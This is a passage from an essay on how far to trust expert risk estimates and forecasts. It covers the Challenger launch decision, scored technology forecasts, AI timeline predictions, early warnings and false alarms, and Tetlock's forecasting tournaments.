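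Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight only where people understand the particular causal chain well. They also think that careful questioning and combining several experts improve the estimates, but they find no evidence that elaborate processing, such as neural networks or fuzzy logic, beats a simple combination. This fits the history of the reactor study, in which specialists did best when they judged parts they knew and used a tree that others could inspect to combine the estimates. Cooke's test could have shown which specialists gave ranges that were too narrow for those parts, but it would not have shown that the tree needed a branch for a wave that could flood every generator at once.

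## The space shuttle Challenger, 1986

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. NASA had flown shuttles 24 times before without losing one, and its managers put the chance of losing one at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Engineers who worked on the shuttle gave figures closer to 1 in 100. Anyone deferring to NASA's experts would have had to choose between estimates that differed by a factor of about 1,000.

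### How Feynman got the two estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compares the two estimates. He interviewed managers and engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, talked informally with engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the main engines, and read NASA's certification records, but he did not run a survey. The figure of 1 in 100 is therefore his summary of what he heard and read, and nobody knows what the median engineer would have said.

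The best-documented high estimate came from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who was also studying the danger of launching a plutonium power supply on the shuttle. He took the outside view and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 past flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 4 percent. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. A shuttle has two boosters, which doubles the risk.

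NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no people. In a 1985 analysis for the same plutonium study, they wrote that a crewed vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. The officials also said crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, NASA's former head of reliability, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything." The article argues that this resistance to probabilistic methods, such as the fault trees reactor engineers were using by then, contributed to the accident.

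The 24 successful flights were too few to show whether the risk of failure was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Even at 1 in 100, NASA would have had a 79 percent chance of completing them all. But Feynman pointed out that near failures are evidence too. A machine with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure should rarely come close to failing, and the shuttle had come close several times.

The engineers also disagreed among themselves. Feynman collected four estimates of the risk from the main engines, which worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, and added his own. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in tests and flights and had failed seriously about 16 times, but only three of those failures came in the second half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this meant at least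 one surprise for every 500 times an engine flew. A shuttle has three engines but can survive some engine failures, so he took 1 in 500 as the minimum risk per flight.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of main engines causing failure, per flight | Chance of no such failure in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| Rocketdyne engineers | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Feynman (a minimum) | 1 in 500 | 76% |
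| Marshall engineers | 1 in 300 | 64% |
| Independent consultant | 1 to 2 in 100 | 7 to 26% |

NASA flew the shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011, and a main engine failure never destroyed an orbiter. That record is some evidence against the consultant's estimate but does little to show which of the other estimates was most accurate. NASA also kept improving the engines during those years.

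The shuttle's full record is more informative. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of two or more losses was 39 percent if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, but about one in a million if it was management's figure of 1 in 100,000. Two losses are compatible with any average rate from about 1 in 20 to 1 in 550, so the record rules out management's figure but does not show that 1 in 100 was exactly right. Columbia broke up because foam from its fuel tank had damaged its wing. Feynman had examined neither the tank nor the wing, but his overall estimate of about one percent is still consistent with the record.

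### The teleconference of 27 January

Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters in steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about 7 millimetres thick, sealed each joint between segments. When a booster ignited, the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the rubber had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would fall well below freezing overnight.

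According to testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the engineers presented their case to NASA by telephone at about 8:45 that evening, using charts they had faxed. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, argued that cold rubber is harder, and compared the difference to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. The first ring would seal more slowly, and by then the joint might have opened too far for the second ring to work. After the 53°F launch in January 1985, he had found jet-black grease between the rings of both boosters, where hot gas had got past the first seal. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

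Marshall's managers answered that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), so temperature did not seem to explain the leaks. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, added that an O-ring had sealed at 30°F in two laboratory tests, though neither used a real joint. He objected to introducing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, since it might ground the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't. He had been trying to get more data on cold rubber since October.

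Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without polling the engineers. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. When a Marshall manager asked if anyone disagreed, nobody spoke. The NASA officials with the final say on the launch never heard that Thiokol had objected.

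Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that a booster was ready to fly, but that night it had felt obliged to show that it was not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Nobody could have proved that; at most, they could have given a probability of failure. The two boosters had six such joints, and Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at a hearing that five of them held.

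### The flights left off the plot

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) estimated that probability in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*. Cherry, in *Challenger*, reprints their introduction for statistics students. Before the accident, O-rings had suffered erosion, overheating or leaks on seven flights. A plot of those seven shows damage from 53°F to 75°F, with the most damaged rings at the two ends, and so no clear trend. Dalal and colleagues write that this plot played an important part in the teleconference. The testimony mostly describes an argument over the flights at 53°F and 75°F, but the Rogers Commission confirms that the managers compared only flights with damage. They left out the undamaged flights, which carry much of the evidence:

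| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 24 flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. Still, Thiokol and NASA had all these figures before the launch. Cherry suggests that the smaller plot might have led to the right answer if the flight at 75°F had damaged one ring instead of two.

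Dalal and colleagues used data from the 23 flights whose boosters NASA had recovered from the sea. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how the probability of damage changed with temperature, then estimated how likely the damage was to become a catastrophic leak. At 31°F (−1°C), the temperature forecast for launch time, they put the chance of disaster at 13 percent or more. At 60°F, it would have been about 2 percent. With seven people on board, waiting for a 60°F day would have reduced the expected deaths from about 0.9 to 0.14.

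These figures are rough, because the three statisticians already knew the outcome and had to extrapolate 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. But even a perfect analysis of this kind would have found that Challenger would probably survive. It would have justified a delay, but it would not have given Marshall's managers the proof they wanted.

### Feynman and the glass of ice water

The writer Amy Shira Teitel recounts how Feynman squeezed a piece of O-ring rubber in a clamp at a public hearing and dipped it in ice water. When he took it out, the rubber did not spring back. Feynman also fought to have his appendix published, and Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* describes him as a lone dissenter who threatened to resign unless the commission published it. But he did not discover the effect of cold. Thiokol had reported to Marshall in August 1985 that the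 rubber's springiness depended on temperature, and Boisjoly had explained the effect to NASA the night before the launch.

Feynman also had a hint from General Donald Kutyna, another commissioner. Feynman later said that Kutyna had mentioned working on his carburettor and asked him what cold does to O-rings. Kutyna said that his information had come from the astronaut Sally Ride, also a commissioner, who had quietly handed him a sheet of test results. The part about Ride rests on Kutyna's recollection, which he shared only after her death in 2012.

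The Rogers Commission also criticised NASA. It found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks because they "got away with it last time", and quoted Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette. Feynman added the comparison of probabilities, and evidence that standards had slipped for the main engines as well as the boosters. He relied for both on engineers who had reached their conclusions before he arrived. As an outsider, he could publish what they told him without endangering his career.

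### Habit or pressure

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their own engineers, to accommodate a major customer. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Over several years, they and their engineers had reviewed each new sign of damage by the accepted procedures and found a reason to tolerate it, until damage looked normal, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

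The seals' history in the Rogers Commission's report fits her account well. The designers had expected no erosion. In a 1977 test the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed, and Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged unacceptable. In 1981 hot gas eroded a ring by 0.053 inches on the second shuttle flight. By 1984, reviewers were willing to accept up to 0.090 inches of erosion, because a ring with a cut of 0.095 inches had sealed in a test. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches, more than twice the maximum that the latest model predicted. Mulloy imposed a formal restriction on further launches and then waived it for six flights in a row.

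Managers were reassured by a "safety factor of three", because erosion had gone only a third as deep as it would take to make a ring fail. Feynman objected that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The model that predicted erosion was only a curve fitted to data, and some data points were twice the fitted value. The shuttle's managers calculated their margin from damage they did not fully understand, whereas the physicists who studied atmospheric ignition had built theirs from deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

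Vaughan's account explains why NASA kept flying with damaged seals for more than four years, but it explains less well why Thiokol changed its mind in half an hour. Mason said the private discussion had brought out tests in which badly cut rings still sealed, but Mulloy testified that the tests on damaged rings had not been done in the cold. Boisjoly felt that NASA was putting the managers under pressure, while Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials said they had rejected the engineers' first recommendation because the data "didn't hold together". They may have believed this, which would support Vaughan's account, since people who see damage as normal will demand strong evidence before they worry about it.

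A few hours later, Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe launch because of ice on the pad. NASA's managers did not take this as an objection and went ahead. The ice did not cause the accident, but the Rogers Commission noted that NASA again seemed to want proof of danger instead of proof of safety. The loss of Columbia also supports Vaughan's account, because foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

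### Specialists and the institution that speaks for them

Both policies from 2017 would have favoured a delay. Lewis's rule would have meant deferring to the people who knew the seals best, and Yudkowsky's test would have raised doubts about an agency that had to keep to a launch schedule and persuade the government to fund it. But applying either policy required knowing that the specialists and the agency disagreed. NASA's most senior managers did not know this on the morning of the launch, and the public had no way to find out.

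Asking what each estimate was based on is more useful than simply trusting engineers over managers. Boisjoly had inspected the used boosters and Ullian had counted failed rockets, while Feynman found nothing comparable behind the figure of 1 in 100,000. Engineers also disagreed with each other. Rocketdyne's engineers thought the main engines about 30 times safer than Marshall's engineers did. Hardy consulted several of his advisers at Marshall during Thiokol's private discussion, and he said that none of them disagreed with him.

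An institution can also convey its specialists' judgement reliably. Feynman thought highly of the way NASA checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as serious. Because the group's job was to find faults, its approval was good evidence that the software worked. The booster engineers, by contrast, needed their managers' support to get a warning to senior officials, and at each level someone could decide that the problem had been resolved.

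An outsider with access to launch records in 1985 could have repeated Ullian's count, found that about 4 percent of solid-fuel rockets had failed, and asked NASA what would make its boosters thousands of times safer. This would not have required Thiokol's internal memos, which outsiders could not read.

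## How often technology forecasts and warnings have been right

Early verdicts on flight, like Rutherford's "moonshine" and NASA's 1 in 100,000, are famous because events seemed to refute them. In 1901 Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of his day, wrote that a flying machine able to carry one man would need a new metal or a new force. Doubling a machine's dimensions gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight, so he expected anything big enough to lift a person to be too heavy. Lord Kelvin, the British physicist, had written in 1896 that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any kind of flight except ballooning. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, in a machine of wood and cloth with a small petrol engine.

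Arthur C. Clarke, the science fiction writer, described two ways of making such mistakes in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a failure of nerve, an expert has all the facts needed but will not accept what they imply. Clarke gave Newcomb as an example, because gliders had already carried people and engines were getting lighter. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital one still undiscovered. One of his examples was Rutherford, who died before anyone knew of fission.

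Clarke also proposed as a law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. This is a claim about how often such scientists are wrong, so a collection of their mistakes can't support it. Suppose scientists call 1,000 proposed inventions impossible and are wrong about 20. A book about those 20 would contain only mistakes, although the scientists were right 98 percent of the time. Few people remember who correctly dismissed a perpetual-motion machine. Clarke's own list of inventions that people had long expected, reprinted in *Welcome to the Future*, includes automobiles, submarines and telephones, but also immortality, levitation and telepathy.

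### Scoring a whole list

To find out how often forecasters are right, someone has to score all their forecasts, including the forgotten ones. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel rate every item. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts rated the items independently on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, and a 5 meant "What were they thinking?" About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower and were counted as accurate.

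About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were accurate, compared with at most 50 percent in any other field. The panel gave some of its best ratings to the forecasts of widespread computer use in business and satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of its worst to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright suggested that computing was easier to forecast because its costs were already falling steadily in 1967.

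Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their main list of 100 innovations. They also rated some of the 25 innovations on a separate "less likely" list as high as 83 percent, so they must have thought the main 100 were more likely than that. This counts against the possibility, which Muehlhauser considered, that they might have meant something weaker.

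The forecasters' mistakes all look like excessive optimism about progress, partly because their forecasts were lists of things that would happen. Such a list can be wrong only if it includes something that doesn't happen, so failing to foresee an invention doesn't lower their score.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluated 81 forecasts about the military technology of 2020, taken from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a tested system, a product on sale or an experimental deployment. They scored each forecast from 0 to 1 and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76. The 38 forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, armour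 and vehicles averaged 0.65.

This is an impressive result for forecasts made 20 years or more ahead, but some of the scoring was generous. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge, and they counted a technology as available even if no army had bought it in quantity. They were strict in other ways, treating "possible, if research goes well" as "will be available" and including forecasts that contradicted each other. For example, one source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aerial gunship, while another expected no such gun on any ground or air platform, so one of them had to be wrong. Kott and Perconti consider their most serious limitation to be that they did not count the technologies forecasters missed, because an army that overlooks a weapon may face it in battle.

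Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues report a much less favourable figure in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), their research began as a study for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. They took dated forecasts from government documents and other sources, and counted one as successful if the event came within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. About 38 percent of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14 percent of those looking 11 years or more ahead. The long forecasts did worse even though the margin for error grows with the period, from 18 months either way on a five-year forecast to six years on a twenty-year one.

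The gap between 14 percent and 0.76 comes partly from the scoring rules. Suppose someone in 1990 expected a technology in 2010. Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a success only if the technology arrived between 2004 and 2016. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, an arrival in 1995 would count, but one in 2012 would not. Their rule mostly tests whether something will happen by a deadline, while Fye and colleagues' rule also tests the date. Fye and colleagues found that events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were better for predicting when. Their forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

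### Why the scores are hard to interpret

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on how well people forecast ten years or more ahead, and found the existing studies difficult to learn from. Many forecasts are too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000, which is true if it means widespread vaccination and false if it means one vaccine for everything. Forecasters also rarely say how confident they are, so nobody can judge their calibration.

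Forecasts also usually lack a baseline for comparison. Nobody in 1967 asked ordinary newspaper readers to judge Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, so it is impossible to tell how much the two men's expertise added. A small study that Kott and Perconti describe does allow a comparison with chance. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen by 2011 and that nine others would not. They were right about 13 of the 18. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about 5 percent of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something, though 18 predictions are too few to tell how much.

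### A mislabelled column in the AI predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Only 15 had already failed, and most of the others gave dates still in the future, so they could not score them all and instead looked at how far ahead each prediction placed the date. Of the 62 predictions they labelled as coming from experts, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The failed predictions showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage and might be repeating their predecessors' mistakes.

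The comparison between experts and non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The column they had read as "expert" actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

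| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers aiming directly at human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The people who had chosen to work on human-level AI expected it soonest, although the numbers are small and the table does not show who was right. This fits two biases that AI Impacts considers plausible in *Accuracy of AI Predictions*: optimists are more likely to become experts on the subject, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

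A poll can avoid publication bias because it includes people who would never have written an article about their doubts. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) reproduce in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Fewer than a fifth expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years. Anyone judging the field by its failed public predictions would have overestimated its optimism.

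Few forecasts of AI timelines can be scored yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. But forecasts of AI benchmark scores resolve within a year or so, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes some forecasts that were too high and others that were too low.

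### Experts against a trend line

Energy costs allow a fairer contest, because a formula can answer the same question as the experts. One candidate is Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost now = first cost × (production now / first production)^(−b)

Production here means the total ever made, and b measures how fast costs fall. If each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 percent, b is about 0.32, and ten doublings reduce the cost to about 11 percent of the original. In a generalised form of Moore's law, costs instead fall by a fixed percentage each year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such formulas on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

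*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared both formulas with the judgement of energy experts. For six technologies, the researchers took the cost ranges that experts had given in earlier years, worked out what each formula would have predicted from the data available at the time, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' did, and their middle estimates were closer to it. The researchers chose the formulas after seeing how energy costs had developed, which gave the formulas an advantage, but both were decades old and had already done well on other technologies.

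Almost all the forecasts in this comparison, whether from experts or statistical models, were too pessimistic about progress. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because government policies and social and market forces changed the whole energy sector. Kahneman and Klein warned that this kind of change makes statistical rules obsolete, but the experts allowed for it even less successfully than the models did. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, many projections are still too pessimistic, above all for solar panels and batteries.

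Experts' ranges were also too narrow. This is common in forecasts of technology costs and performance, according to Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*. But a formula needs data, and experts are often the only source for a technology too new to have any, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. Researchers can get around this by asking experts questions they can answer better. In a study described in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much each installation needed customising. They then used the record of similar technologies to turn the answers into rates of cost reduction. The resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent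 for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power.

Experts in these studies overestimated some new technologies and underestimated others, so the studies do not support a general rule in either direction. Kahn and Wiener expected too much in most fields outside computing, and the military forecasters expected too much of weapons, while energy experts expected too little. The AI predictions that had come due by 2012 were too early, but the sample included only predictions that someone had chosen to publish.

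### Early warnings and false alarms

Warnings have to be checked separately from forecasts, because a technology can arrive on schedule and turn out to be harmless. *Late lessons from early warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency, an EU body, collects warnings that governments were slow to act on. The first volume (2001) had 14 case studies, and the second (2013) added 20. In one case from the first volume, Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban white asbestos until 1999. Another case is about CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them in 1987, two years after other scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica.

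The cases are good evidence that authorities can ignore a sound warning for decades. But the agency mostly chose hazards that had already proved real, so the cases don't show how often warnings are sound. It could have found 34 such cases whether half of all warnings were right or only one in 500.

In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined the opposite mistake by reviewing 88 cases that other writers, many of them critics of regulation, had called false alarms. They agreed that only four were false alarms: the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and measures against a corn blight that did not return as feared. They classified most of the others as real risks, unsettled cases, or alarms that had never led to regulation.

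Hansen and Tickner's count of four false alarms in 88 cases does not mean that 95 percent of warnings are right. They counted an alarm as false only if the authorities had acted on it and later evidence showed that the action was unnecessary. This definition is reasonable for studying the cost of precaution, but it excludes scares that officials correctly ignored, which matter to someone deciding whether to believe a warning. It also leaves out many unsettled cases that may be false, because scientists can rarely prove that a substance is harmless.

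Both samples came from people arguing for a position, so neither gives a fair estimate of how often warnings are right. The agency published *Late lessons* to argue for acting on early evidence of harm, and Hansen and Tickner shared that aim, while the critics who supplied the 88 cases wanted to show that regulators overreact. The review does show that most of the critics' examples were weaker than they claimed. A fair estimate would require collecting every warning published in a given year, before anyone knew the outcome, and scoring them all decades later.

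### Eminent scientists who stood alone and were wrong

Some distinguished scientists have made serious errors, so a lone warning can be wrong even when it comes from one of them. Linus Pauling had won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace when he and the surgeon Ewan Cameron reported in 1976 that terminal cancer patients who took large doses of vitamin C lived about four times as long as similar patients who did not. They had compared the patients with old hospital records instead of assigning the treatment at random. The Mayo Clinic ran a randomised trial and found no benefit. Pauling objected that earlier chemotherapy had weakened the trial's patients, so the clinic ran another trial with patients who had not had chemotherapy, and again found no benefit.

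Wrongly dismissing a danger can do as much harm as missing a warning. Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley who had helped to identify the first known cancer gene in a virus, argued from 1987 that HIV was harmless and did not cause AIDS. Drugs that attack the virus sharply reduced deaths in the 1990s, which is hard to explain if he was right. In 2000 President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa appointed him to an advisory panel on AIDS, and Mbeki's government delayed providing the drugs. Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

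Otto Rössler, a German biochemist known for his contribution to chaos theory, warned in 2008 that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider might swallow the Earth. Physicists who checked his argument found that he had misunderstood general relativity. Their finding is better evidence against his warning than the collider's safe operation is.

### How far to trust a lone warning

These three failures cannot supply a base rate any more than Szilard's success can, because people remember all four for how they ended. But an invented base rate can show how much a check on a warning is worth. Suppose 1 in 50 lone warnings is right. A check passes 90 percent of the warnings that are right and 10 percent of those that are wrong. Out of 1,000 warnings:

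| | Right | Wrong | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Those that pass one check | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| Those that also pass a second, independent check | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate if right / pass rate if wrong)

The odds that a warning is right start at 1 to 49. Passing the check multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or 9, which gives odds of 9 to 49, a probability of about 15 percent. A warning that fails the check has about a 1 in 440 chance of being right.

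The 15 percent figure depends heavily on the invented assumption that 1 in 50 warnings is right. If 1 in 10 were right, a warning that passed one check would be right half the time, and if 1 in 500 were right, it would be right less than 2 percent of the time. Since nobody knows the true figure, it makes sense to improve the check. If 1 in 50 warnings is right, a check that let through only 1 percent of wrong warnings would raise the share of passing warnings that are right from 15 percent to about 65 percent.

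A useful check is one that a wrong warning will probably fail. A direct experiment is one such check, and Szilard and Fermi showed in 1939 that it could be inexpensive. Eminence, sincerity and confidence are not useful checks, since Pauling and Duesberg had all three and were still wrong. When an experiment is too dangerous, critics can redo the calculation with their own inputs and look for natural events that would already have revealed the effect, as physicists did with stars and cosmic rays. A warning about the distant future may also imply a prediction about next year that anyone can check. If the person who gave the warning refuses to name such a prediction, this check is unavailable and the odds that the warning is right do not change.

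A second check multiplies the odds again only if it can catch errors the first one missed. The rival laboratories that studied uranium in the 1930s failed to correct one another because they shared a false assumption.

A check can also be so strict that it rejects correct forecasts and warnings. In 1934 a vote of physicists would probably have rejected Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Almost no true warning about a rare accident could meet the standard of proof that managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center set for Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch. Even a check that looks rigorous can't help separate right warnings from wrong ones if it rejects both equally often.

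Even a 15 percent chance that a warning is true can justify acting on it. Suppose that ignoring a true warning costs 1,000 units, that acting on any warning costs 100, and that acting always prevents the harm. Acting on all 1,000 warnings would cost 100,000 units and prevent only 20,000 units of harm. Acting on just the 116 that pass the check would cost 11,600 and prevent 18,000, a gain of 6,400, so checking all 1,000 warnings is worthwhile if each check costs less than 6.4 units. But 98 of the 116 precautions would prove unnecessary, more than five for every necessary one, and someone who counted only the false alarms might wrongly conclude that the policy had failed.

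## Forecasting tournaments and superforecasters

A forecasting tournament avoids the main problems with scoring old technology forecasts. The organisers write questions with clear answers and deadlines, entrants give probabilities before anyone knows the outcome, and every forecast is scored. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the first large study of this kind in the 1980s. That study and a bigger tournament, which his team won between 2011 and 2015, are the main evidence for trusting many people's combined forecasts over one specialist's opinion.

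### Tetlock's experts and the chimpanzee

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that most had doctorates and that they averaged 12 years of experience. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent or in between, and the expert divided the probability among them. Over almost 20 years the experts made about 28,000 forecasts, which contained more than 82,000 separate probabilities.

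Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner summarise the results in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The average expert did only slightly better than giving every outcome the same chance, a strategy Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. A simple rule that predicted more of the same did slightly better than the average expert, and formal statistical models beat everyone.

The experts' accuracy depended on how they thought. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs" and "foxes", terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs applied one big idea to everything and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many ideas and doubted themselves more. Foxes did better than random guessing and sometimes better than the simple rule, while hedgehogs did worse than both. Foxes also learned more from surprises. Collins reports that they moved their beliefs by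 59 percent of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by only 19 percent.

This result counts against trusting people who reason from one big idea, but it describes averages over many questions. A hedgehog can still be right on a question that the big idea fits, as Szilard was about neutrons. The hedgehogs' average forecast was also more accurate than 95 percent of individual hedgehogs and about as accurate as the foxes' average, because the hedgehogs' extreme mistakes were in different directions and cancelled out.

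The experts in Tetlock's study did far better than the Berkeley undergraduates he also tested, so the study does not show that experts know no more than anyone else, though people often cite it as proof of that. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the questions were hard and left out absurd answers, so experts got no credit for knowing that an economy won't grow a million percent. The study does show that experts forecast no better in their own field than outside it. But it covered politics and economics, so it is weak evidence about engineers who get quick feedback on their judgements.

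In an exercise more directly relevant to technological risk, Tetlock asked experts to split a question, such as whether Quebec would leave Canada, into many detailed scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58, and the foxes' totals averaged 2.09. Foxes could imagine more ways for things to happen, and they gave each too much weight. Reactor engineers also split a disaster into many paths, but they had failure records for most of the parts. Without such records, listing more scenarios can make a danger look more likely even when nobody has learned anything new about it.

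### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, started a tournament between five research teams. Tetlock led one of them, the Good Judgment Project, with the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Don Moore. Over four years, several thousand volunteers answered about 500 questions on topics such as elections, wars and exchange rates. Most questions had deadlines less than a year away, and volunteers could revise their forecasts whenever they liked.

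The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions to measure the effect of each. Some worked alone and others discussed the questions in online teams. Some also took about an hour of training in using base rates, averaging estimates and avoiding common biases. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner report that training improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent and that teams were 23 percent more accurate than individuals in the first year.

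After that year the project put the top 2 percent or so of its forecasters, about 60 people, in elite teams and called them superforecasters. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, had averaged 0.25, against 0.37 for everyone else. The project added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, so these are about 0.125 and 0.185 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

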